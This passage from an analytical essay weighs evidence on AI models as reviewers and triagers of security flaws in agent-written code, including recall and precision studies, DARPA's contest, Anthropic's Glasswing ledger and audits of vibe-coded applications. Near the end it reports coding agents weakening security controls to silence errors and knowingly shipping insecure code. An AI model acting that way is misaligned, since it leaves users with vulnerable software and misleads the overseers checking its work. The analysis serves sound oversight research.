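If a single run has a 50% chance of catching a flaw, three runs would catch it 87.5% of the time. Semgrep mentions a case in which a model reported a known vulnerability in only 8% of runs. At that rate, a 90% chance of catching it would take 28 runs. Repetition can't help with a flaw that the model never notices, and each extra run adds false alarms.

An overseer also needs a rule for combining the results of repeated reviews. Suppose a coding agent can request a new review after each attempted repair, and the overseer accepts the code as soon as one review is clean. If each review independently has a 50% chance of missing a flaw, an unrepaired flaw has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three reviews. The extra reviews improve safety only if each alarm stays open until someone shows that it was false or that the repair worked. Semgrep warns of a similar problem in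 software that tracks vulnerabilities, which often treats a finding as fixed when it disappears from the latest scan, even though the reviewer may just have missed it.

A model's findings also depend on what it is asked to look for. Claude Code has a built-in command for general security reviews, designed for checking changes rather than whole applications. When Semgrep ran it on three whole applications, it found one cross-site scripting flaw in total, and it often missed problems that the agent had reported when asked about one type of flaw. Still, an overseer who sees only "no issues found" can't tell which types of flaw the model looked for.

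### Higher scores on ten small projects

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three models with three scanners on ten C# projects that contained 63 known flaws. The paper gives an average F1 score for each detector. The other figures in this table come from adding up its results for the ten projects.

| Detector | Flaws found (of 63) | False alarms | Precision | Average F1 | F1 from the totals |
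|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 19 | 74% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 13 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 18 | 74% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 15 | 74% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CodeQL | 21 | 5 | 81% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| SonarQube | 13 | 2 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The models found more flaws than any scanner. They raised far more false alarms than CodeQL and SonarQube, but about as many as Snyk Code. The published averages exaggerate the models' lead because they weight all projects equally. Snyk Code scored zero on two projects with only four flaws between them, which pulled its average down from 0.70 to 0.55.

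The scoring was also more lenient for the models. All three gave wrong line numbers, so the researchers considered the location of a finding within a file only for the scanners. The models sometimes reported up-to-date libraries as obsolete, probably because newer versions had come out after their training ended.

The models' precision of 74% to 79% is much higher than the 14% and 18% in Semgrep's test, but the code was very different. Each C# project had 3,000 to 5,500 characters, about two or three pages of text, and an average of six flaws. With so many flaws in so little code, a reviewer that reports something suspicious will often be right. The listed flaws were also mostly ones that scanners have rules for, such as SQL injection, weak encryption and passwords written into the code. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well AI reviewers find missing checks, where they should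 have the biggest advantage.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of a contest between automatic systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on challenges built from 24 real open-source projects, including Wireshark and the data-transfer tool curl. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers modelled most of the 63 target flaws on past vulnerabilities but planted them by hand, so that the language models could not remember them from training.

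According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the detection rate from 77% to 86%.

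The 86% is the combined recall of all seven systems. It counts a flaw as found if any system found it, so the recall of a single system may have been much lower. No system found the other nine flaws. On Wireshark, NIST saw scanners find planted bugs three times as often as existing ones, which is another reason not to expect the same recall on ordinary flaws. Recall on real flaws can't be calculated from the 18 that the systems found, because nobody knows how many others they missed.

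The contest also did not test AI reviewers by themselves. Zhang and colleagues explain that all the teams used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes and other abnormal behaviour. Language models helped write useful inputs, and in most systems they also searched the code for suspicious places. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program behave abnormally. This requirement filters out many false alarms, but it suits memory errors, which can crash a program, better than missing permission checks, which usually don't.

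The scoring discouraged false reports only mildly. A system lost 6% of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions for that challenge were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. Many wrong submissions could therefore be worthwhile for a team if they led to a few more correct ones. An overseer who has to read every report would probably want a heavier penalty for false ones.

### Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws

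In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) also uses its models to search open-source projects itself, and publishes the running totals. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
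| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The published flaws include missing checks that a scanner would have trouble recognising. One in Gitea, a service for hosting code, let someone with a key for one repository extract data from another. One in Temporal, which manages long-running tasks, let users of one workspace change or delete tasks in another. Seven of the listed CVEs are in Wireshark, where the scanners that NIST tested found an average of 9% of the existing bugs. AI reviewers can find serious flaws in software that people have examined for years.

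The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, a very high precision. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says it prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws when reporting. The precision of the other 31,590 could be quite different. The 94.2% also includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

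VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date as VulnCheck's count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar mismatch in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

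These numbers are weaker evidence against the models' accuracy than VulnCheck suggests. A duplicate can be a correct alarm about a flaw that someone else reported first. A low number of patches may just mean that maintainers lack time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that it is partly right and partly based on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

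VulnCheck's strongest evidence comes from curl. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were confirmed as low severity, and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. Even if all nine are real, precision would be 44%, less than half the rate the security firms found.

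Different standards may explain some of the gap, because a firm can confirm that a bug is real while a maintainer decides that it isn't a security problem. But Garrity reports that an earlier set of five findings in curl contained three plain false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability. Precision also falls when code has few flaws left to find, as the base rate formula predicts. An overseer therefore shouldn't expect 94% everywhere, although one project isn't enough to show how common results like curl's are.

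The models also rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high severity, while maintainers called 51.3% critical or high, by Garrity's count. Such ratings would be little help to an overseer who has time for only the most severe reports, because they put nearly everything in the top two categories.

AI models now find possible vulnerabilities faster than people can review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company's new service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends findings to projects that ask for them, without human review. This speeds up reporting, but maintainers then have to sort out the false alarms themselves.

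### Finding many flaws doesn't show that few remain

The number of flaws a reviewer finds equals its recall multiplied by the number that exist. If a reviewer finds 100 real flaws in a project, it may have caught 91% of 110 or 10% of 1,000. The reports look the same in both cases, but the code the reviewer passed is much more dangerous in the second. Anthropic's ledger is good evidence that its models can find flaws, but it doesn't show that a project is free of them, because nobody has counted the flaws the models missed.

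Schneier complained earlier in the project, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withheld the details behind its results. The ledger partly addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding before the finding itself, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered it. But even a complete and honest list of findings would not include the flaws that no one found.

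Two independent reviews of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If one reviewer finds 30 real flaws and another finds 20, with 10 in common, the second has found a third of the first one's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total. Together the reviewers have found 40, so about 20 remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to catch and miss the same flaws, which is likely when both are language models.

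For current models, the available figures usually give only part of what an overseer needs. Anthropic reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. That is a large improvement in recall, but Anthropic gives no false alarm rate. The ledger gives precision without recall, and the two figures can't be combined because they come from different code and different tasks. SPLASH, the method that Rahman and colleagues tested, was fairly good at choosing a secure program over an insecure one, but this doesn't show how likely the chosen program is to be flawed. GitHub describes its Security Lab's auditing agent as very effective at finding missing access checks, but this is a developer's assessment of its own tool.

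The missing figures could make a big difference. Suppose that 8% of an agent's working programs are insecure, as Rahman and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol on 80 tasks:

| Reviewer's recall | False alarm rate | Risk after a clean review | Precision of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 1.4% | 43% |
| 85% | 50% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 40% | 10% | 5.5% | 26% |

A reviewer as good as the first would be far more useful than the scanners in the same study, whose clean results lowered the risk only to 7.7%. A reviewer like the second would also lower the risk considerably, but about seven in eight of its alarms would be false. An overseer can't use a list of real flaws, however long, to tell which row applies. That requires testing the reviewer on secure and insecure programs of the kind the agent writes.

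### Models reviewing their own code

Many organisations already rely on coding agents to review their own code, according to the survey that Kerner reported. In the experiments described earlier, DeepSeek produced more programs that both worked and were judged secure when it criticised and revised its own code, but human reviewers still found the target weakness in many of GPT-4o's revised programs.

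One possible reason is that a model may not use what it knows about a risk until someone mentions it. GPT-4o could repair its inadequate redirect check once the researchers mentioned the type of risk, so it already had the necessary knowledge. Claude Code likewise found more flaws in Semgrep's test when the request named one type. Asking about specific weaknesses may therefore be an easy way to improve a model's review of its own code, though it can only help with weaknesses that someone thought to name.

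These results don't show that a model judges its own code less well than other code. A different model might have missed the same flaws in GPT-4o's programs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need at least two models that each review both their own and the other's code. Here are two imaginary outcomes, with the reviewer's recall in each cell:

| | Model A's code | Model B's code |
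|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1: A reviews | 50% | 70% |
| Outcome 1: B reviews | 40% | 60% |
| Outcome 2: A reviews | 50% | 70% |
| Outcome 2: B reviews | 70% | 50% |

In both outcomes, model A is 20 percentage points worse at finding flaws in its own code than in model B's. In outcome 1, model B is also 20 points worse on A's code, so A's flaws are harder to find. In outcome 2, each model does better on the other's code, which suggests that each may have a blind spot for its own mistakes. The test would also have to measure false alarms, since a model might be more willing to criticise unfamiliar code.

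Neither Semgrep's test nor the comparison by Gnieciak and Szandala used this design, so they can't show whether such a blind spot exists or how large it is. If it does exist, agents that check their own code would find a smaller share of vulnerabilities than tests on other people's code suggest. Using a different model as the reviewer would avoid a blind spot specific to one model, but not mistakes that both models make.

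## AI models used to sort scanner alarms

Developers also use AI reviewers for triage, sorting a scanner's alarms into real flaws and false alarms. After the scanner runs, a model reads the code around each alarm and discards the alarms it judges false, so people see only the rest. The main attraction is the time saved. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm. The models tested took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents per alarm.

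### Why triage can't raise recall

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are flawed. It flags 50 of the flawed programs and 200 sound ones. A model then discards 180 of the false alarms, but also 10 of the correct ones.

| | Flawed programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 50 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Scanner, then model | 40 | 20 | 67% | 40% |

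The model never receives the 50 flawed programs that the scanner passed, so even a perfect model would leave recall at 50%. Recall falls further if the model discards correct alarms. Recall after triage is r × s, where r is the scanner's recall and s is the share of correct alarms that the model keeps.

Residual risk, the share of passed programs that are flawed, can fall even when triage lets more flawed programs through. The scanner alone passed 750 programs, of which 50 (6.7%) were flawed. After triage, 940 had passed, of which 60 (6.4%) were flawed. The share fell slightly because the model cleared 180 sound programs along with the ten additional flawed ones.

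### Agents on the artificial suite

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well three agent frameworks, programs that let a language model work with files and tools, judged scanner alarms. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model search a project over many rounds, while Aider finished in one. Each framework ran with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. For comparison, each model also judged the alarms from a single prompt containing the flagged file.

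The first set of alarms came from running CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern on the OWASP Benchmark, the artificial Java suite. At least one scanner flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 sound programs. One of these false alarms, simplified, concerns the following code:

```
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);
String bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The visitor controls `param`, but the program runs a command containing only the fixed text stored in the map under `keyA`. CodeQL and Semgrep don't track the map's two entries separately, so they treat anything read from it as tainted. A model that reads the four lines can identify the alarm as false.

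Claude with SWE-agent did best, reducing the share of sound programs still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%. Claude with a single prompt reduced it to 23.0%. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases in which the agent was right and the single prompt was wrong. In about half of them, the agent had read other files, such as helper classes or settings.

The same agent also discarded 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it reviewed, or 22%. Precision rose from about 52% to 93%, but recall fell from at least 97% to about 78%. About a fifth of the programs that passed both stages were flawed. Xiong and Zhang measured this loss on the artificial suite only for Claude with SWE-agent. The other combinations may have discarded a larger or smaller share of real flaws, which their false alarm rates would not show.

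The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw. The agent discarded about 1% of the SQL injection flaws and 2% of the command injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws, 85% of the weak hashing flaws, and 77% of the trust boundary violations, in which a program stores outside data where other code will assume it is safe. The last three types and insecure cookies account for 289 of the 314 lost flaws. According to Xiong and Zhang, the agent may dismiss such alarms as advice about good practice, or assume protections that don't exist.

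Claude with SWE-agent may have done worse than guessing on alarms about weak encryption. Xiong and Zhang describe 47 false alarms about weak encryption that agents failed to discard. If Claude with SWE-agent kept all 47, it kept 41% of the false alarms but only 23% of the real flaws. The agents often kept these alarms because they had noticed a different problem, such as an error message that revealed internal details. Keeping an alarm for this reason counts as a mistake in the scoring, even if the other problem is real.

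### Real Java projects changed both the ranking and the level

For the second test, Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on Vul4J, a collection of 79 real Java vulnerabilities, and drew 50 of the resulting 3,426 alarms at random. They judged 31 false and 19 real. One researcher labelled nearly all of them. An alarm counted as real if it described the code accurately, even if an attacker could not exploit the problem.

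The counts below come from the published percentages. Some totals are lower than 31 or 19, apparently because some runs produced no usable verdict.

| Model and method | Artificial suite: sound programs still flagged | Real projects: false alarms kept | Real projects: real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SWE-agent | 6.3% | 10 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| Claude, Aider | 14.3% | 7 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
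| Claude, OpenHands | 14.9% | 10 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude, single prompt | 23.0% | 12 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek, SWE-agent | 13.1% | 14 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek, Aider | 13.2% | 14 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek, OpenHands | 15.8% | 19 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| DeepSeek, single prompt | 11.2% | 10 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 14.1% | 3 of 28 | 9 of 19 |
| GPT-5, Aider | 20.3% | 2 of 27 | 8 of 14 |
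| GPT-5, OpenHands | 16.3% | 2 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 20.4% | 4 of 28 | 8 of 14 |

Claude with SWE-agent was the best combination on the artificial suite, but on real projects it kept a larger share of false alarms than seven of the other eleven combinations. With every method, Claude and DeepSeek left more false alarms on real projects than on the artificial suite. GPT-5 left fewer, but it discarded about half or more of the real flaws.

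GPT-5 with OpenHands removed the largest share of false alarms, 93%. But of the 40 alarms it discarded, 12 (30%) were real, compared with 38% of all the alarms it judged. An overseer who ignored the discarded alarms would therefore miss alarms almost as likely to be real as those on the original list. DeepSeek with OpenHands discarded no real flaws, but it removed only 12 of the 31 false alarms. Because the sample contained only 19 real flaws, the share of real flaws it would discard in general could still be as high as about 15%.

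The best combination, Claude with SWE-agent, did much better on a third set, 50 CodeQL alarms from five C and C++ projects. It discarded 21 of the 22 false alarms and only 1 of the 28 real ones. The vulnerable code dated from after Claude's training, so the model couldn't have memorised the fixes. However, at least 12 of the false alarms were about variables that CodeQL wrongly reported as unused. An agent can rule that out by searching for a later use, which is much easier than deciding whether a check is adequate. The result shows that agents can triage some alarms reliably, but it's weak evidence about security alarms in general.

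### SastBench and findings presumed false

In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) built a larger test without labelling the alarms by hand. They combined 299 real CVEs with 2,438 entries made from Semgrep's findings in the same projects, and presumed that all the Semgrep entries were false alarms. To reduce mislabelling, they left out findings that were in the same function as a known vulnerability or had the same CWE number.

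Feiglin and Dar defend the presumption partly by citing a report from the company Ghost Security. According to Help Net Security's *91% noise*, the report found that over 91% of alarms in nearly 3,000 projects were false. But if 9% of the presumed-false entries were real, the benchmark would contain about 220 unlabelled flaws alongside its 299 labelled ones.

These unlabelled flaws would distort the scores. The best-scoring agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed security prompt, kept about 1,030 entries, of which 174 were CVEs, so its published precision was 17%. If it kept 58% of the unlabelled flaws, as it did of the CVEs, its true precision would be about 29%, and it would have discarded about 90 real flaws, with the benchmark counting each discard as correct.

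| Model and method | CVEs kept | Precision | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 58% | 17% | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed prompt | 72% | 14% | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged code only | 69% | 13% | 0.072 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, basic agent | 24% | 10% | −0.020 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. An agent that kept every alarm would have a precision of 11%. Even the best agent improved the list only slightly, and it lost 42% of the CVEs. Mislabelled entries could explain some of the low precision but not the lost CVEs.

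One of the CVEs was in a check that was supposed to allow redirects only within a website. The basic Claude agent assumed from a variable's name that the value was safe. With the detailed prompt, Claude examined the check itself and found that it let some outside addresses through.

Feiglin and Dar also tested whether a program could tell the CVEs from the Semgrep findings without investigating the code. Their best simple classifier reached a correlation of 0.26 on projects it hadn't been trained on, higher than any agent's. They call this limited success, but it suggests that some of the score can come from recognising an entry's source. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier, unlike the agents, was trained on other entries from the benchmark.

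The benchmark also differs from real triage because Semgrep may not have flagged many of the CVEs. The share of CVEs an agent keeps is therefore not the share of Semgrep's correct alarms the agent would keep.

### When the model doesn't answer

A triage system also needs a rule for alarms that the model fails to judge. *QASecClaw* describes a system that sends Semgrep's alarms to the model Qwen 3.5 Plus in batches of 15 files. If the model times out or returns an unreadable answer, the system keeps every alarm in the batch.

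This happened in 10 to 15 of about 122 batches on the OWASP Benchmark, mostly because of network problems. False alarms fell from 560 to 64, and the system lost 40 of the 1,273 real flaws that Semgrep had found. If the failed batches were typical, they contained about 46 to 69 false alarms and 104 to 157 real flaws. Most of the remaining false alarms may therefore be ones the model never judged. A system that discarded unanswered alarms would also have lost the real flaws in those batches, several times as many as the model discarded by mistake.

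Qwen's own mistakes were concentrated in one type of flaw. The paper's recall figures imply that Qwen discarded 33 of the 40 real trust boundary violations, although the paper gives the number as 48, which is more than the total. Claude with SWE-agent had also discarded most flaws of this type. However, Qwen discarded only one of the 130 weak encryption flaws, so Claude's weakness on those flaws isn't common to all triage systems.

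### When the model answers wrongly

Keeping unanswered alarms doesn't help when the model gives a confident wrong answer. A reviewer can confirm a flaw by finding one way to trigger it, but has to rule out every way before safely discarding an alarm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the decision to discard an alarm to Frama-C, the sound analyzer that NIST tested. In the paper's system, EVIDENT, a model writes a small program that sets up the code around the alarm, and Frama-C checks whether the reported error can occur there. EVIDENT discards the alarm only if Frama-C rules the error out, and keeps it if the analysis fails.

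They tested this on 200 alarms from Android device drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs:

| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex agent | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex agent, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens, an earlier triage system | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

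EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy because it keeps more false alarms, but it loses no real bugs. Its guarantee isn't complete, since the small program may leave out something that matters. When the researchers let the model choose the range of input values and skipped the checks on its program, the system lost nine real bugs. They developed those checks on the same 200 alarms, so EVIDENT may lose real bugs on other code.

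Other systems give program analysis a smaller role. At Tencent, Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA, which uses static analysis to find the conditions for reaching an error and has a model judge whether those conditions can occur. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model. GPT-4o with a basic prompt removed 45% of the false alarms and 34% of the real bugs. *VulnSAGE* (2026) uses program analysis to check the facts behind a model's verdict, and reports discarding 89 of 97 false alarms and 5 of 90 real defects.

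Developers can improve the scanner's rules instead of filtering its alarms. Sajadi and colleagues changed CodeQL's rules to recognise common causes of false alarms, which removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had reviewed. The new rules still detected seven of eight real flaws, but eight is too few to estimate reliably how many real flaws the rules would miss.

### Vendors' figures

Semgrep has published several figures of about 96% for its triage assistant, and they measure different things. In *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025), Semgrep reports that the assistant recognised 96% of the real flaws among more than 2,000 findings labelled by the company's researchers. The assistant missed the other 4% or so, and the figure excludes flaws the scanner never reported. The assistant recognised only 41% of the false alarms.

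On a Semgrep product page, 96% is instead how often the assistant is right when it calls an alarm false. The agreement rates in the earlier post imply that about 45% of the findings were real, which would put this figure at about 93%. The product page may describe a later version of the assistant.

*Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* (Li and Jayaram, 2025) reports the largest claimed reduction in alarms. Semgrep's assistant reportedly filtered out about 60% of new findings, and customers agreed with over 96% of the decisions they checked. Customers chose which decisions to check, so errors in the others were not counted.

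Even if exactly 4% of the discarded findings were real, the assistant could discard a large share of the real flaws. Of 1,000 findings, it would discard 600, including 24 real flaws. If only 100 of the 1,000 were real, it would discard 24% of them. The post doesn't report how many findings were real, so the actual share could be much smaller or larger.

Some other vendors' figures don't measure triage errors. Ghost Security's 91% is for scanner alarms before any model has sorted them. Endor Labs counts missed flaws, reporting a recall of 43.5% for its own product and 21.1% for CodeQL, but its test measures how well tools find flaws rather than sort alarms.

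A customer can measure the loss directly by having people check a random sample of the discarded alarms. If a sample of 300 contained no real flaws, the customer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all discarded alarms were real.

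## Whole applications and larger changes written by coding agents

Most studies that check detectors against independent labels use short programs that a model wrote in one reply. Coding agents also build whole applications and change large existing codebases. These give a detector more context but also more code to search, and an application can have flaws that a single function can't, such as a protection that covers some pages and not others.

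### Finding and auditing 200 AI-written applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied vibe-coded programs, whose creators describe what they want in plain language and leave nearly all the programming to an agent. Because such programs are not labeled, the researchers searched GitHub for Claude Code's settings folder and for a line of metadata left by Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, tiny projects and very large ones.

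A settings folder shows only that somebody used the tool, so the researchers also examined each project's commits, the saved changes that make up its history. Agents often sign their commits, for instance by listing Claude as a co-author. A project qualified only if an agent had signed the first commit, at least 90% of all commits, and the commits that contributed at least 90% of the code. This left 9,041 projects, with a median of 8,254 lines of code. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers drew 200 of these at random.

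Four AI reviewers audited each application. They were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, each run once with OpenAI's security instructions and once with a popular open-source set that includes conventional scanners.

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Reports from the 800 audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
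| After an agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each one | 1,287 |
| After two researchers reviewed the rest | 1,186 |

The checking agent traced whether outside input could reach the flaw, looked for protections along the way and tried a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the findings that the agent had confirmed and rejected the 8% that they didn't both judge exploitable. It's less clear how many real flaws the agent had discarded, because the researchers reviewed only the findings it kept.

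Two outside experts audited 20 of the applications for missed flaws, without seeing the reports, and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is below 15%. Because that limit is based on finding no misses in 20 applications, it applies to the share of applications in which an expert would find an additional flaw, not to the share of flaws missed. The reviewers also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, but only some of those flaws became public after the models were trained, so the models may have seen the others in training.

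### What the auditors found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, with a median of six flaws among those 182. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical, 47% high, 25% medium and 9% low. They sorted the flaws by category in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of risks to web applications. The last column below is a rough judgement based on how scanners work, not a finding of the study.

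| Category | Flaws | Critical or high | Applications affected | Can a general scanner rule describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 79% | 64% | Seldom |
| Injection | 199 | 74% | 54% | Usually |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 71% | 52% | Sometimes |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 79% | 37% | Usually |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 56% | 37% | Sometimes |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 62% | 28% | Usually |
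| Logging failures | 64 | 16% | 29% | Sometimes |
| Insecure design | 62 | 39% | 25% | Seldom |
| Exception mishandling | 41 | 20% | 16% | Sometimes |
| Data integrity failures | 12 | 33% | 6% | Sometimes |

By this judgement, general rules could usually describe about a third of the flaws and could seldom describe another third. In one injection flaw, an application wrote an outside service's response straight into a web page, a data flow that taint analysis can trace. In one cryptographic flaw, a function called `encrypt` only converted login tokens to base64, which anyone can reverse. A rule could look for that conversion in any program.

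Access control is harder because the correct behaviour differs from one application to the next. One application contained code like this, shortened here and with the names changed:

```
app.use('/new', checkKey, newPages)
app.post('/frames', getFrames)
app.post('/speech', getText)
```

The agent had made a new group of pages check for an API key, a kind of password for programs, but had left 11 older pages without the check. A scanner can easily detect this difference, but many applications have public pages on purpose, so it is a flaw only if the owner meant to protect the older pages too. Whether the online shop's order page is flawed also depends on what its owner intended. An AI reviewer can guess the intent in both cases, but only the owner can confirm it.

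Some authentication failures are easier for a rule to detect than others. A rule can find a password written into the source code. The flaw in another application, whose login page asked for a password but never checked it, would be harder to detect. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added once the database could store passwords, but the agent never added it.

The categories are broad. Broken access control, for example, also includes path traversal, which most scanners have rules for. But the Java study by Li and colleagues showed that a scanner can miss a vulnerability even when it has a rule for it.

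Deng and colleagues assert that conventional tools can hardly handle such a varied collection, but they did not test this or compare their findings with scanner output. One set of instructions included scanners, so a scanner may have first flagged some of the 1,186 flaws.

The 91% also isn't a base rate for all code written by agents, because the selection rules favour projects that people barely touched. A company that reviews its agents' work may release far fewer flaws. Claude Code audited applications it had written, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes, although the second agent would have caught some of those.

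### Flaws that appear as an application grows

The researchers also traced how each flaw arose. In 55% of cases, the agent had left out a protection that the request never mentioned, as models also do when they write short programs. But 260 flaws (22%) came from the way the application changed over time. In 110 cases, the agent had applied a protection in one place and not in others. In 100, it had weakened a security control to make an error go away. The other 50 came from temporary code that nobody finished. A model that writes one short program in a single reply has little opportunity to make these mistakes, so a detector's score on short programs is weak evidence of how well it catches them.

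Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and had agents redo the work in 1,680 runs with different models and instructions. The flaw reappeared in 434 runs. In 90 of those, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. An overseer who reads the agent's notes may therefore learn about some flaws that a scan of the code would miss.

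### When an application has several flaws

Studies of short programs usually count each program as either caught or missed, which can be misleading for an application with six flaws. If a detector finds each flaw with probability r, independently of the others, it finds at least one of n flaws with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n and all of them with probability r^n. For six flaws:

| Recall per flaw | Finds at least one | Finds all six |
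|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 99.6% | 5% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 53% |

A detector with 30% recall would correctly flag 88% of such applications. If an agent then repaired everything the detector reported, each application would still have about four flaws on average.

Scanners may also flag nearly every whole application that agents build. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build 400 small and medium-sized web applications from 100 specifications, then scanned the source code, the libraries and the running applications. After likely false alarms were removed, 6,721 findings remained, with between 3 and 44 in every application. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit them. When every application has findings, an overseer can't tell a dangerous application from a safe one just by whether the scan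 found something.

The number of alarms can also be misleading. Checks of the source code and libraries together reported about seven findings per application in Python and JavaScript but only 0.6 in PHP. Andročec ran no library check for PHP, and the dedicated PHP scanner raised four alarms across 60 applications. Scans of the running applications found about 11 problems per application in all three languages. The PHP applications may therefore look safer only because the tools covered less of them.

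Half of the applications came from prompts with an extra paragraph of security requirements. These applications had about a third fewer findings overall, but high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398. The agents used roughly twice as many libraries, often to add logins or password storage, and some of the new libraries depended on packages with known vulnerabilities. In the agents' own code, high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54. An overseer could conclude that the extra paragraph helped or hurt, depending on which findings they counted.

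### How much scanners add to other methods

An earlier study covered only 12 applications but included a manual check of the findings. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, confirmed 75 flaws in applications that Claude Code had written:

| Method | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Only scanners of the source code or libraries | 28 |
| Only scans of the running application | 24 |
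| Only manual tests | 11 |
| More than one method | 12 |

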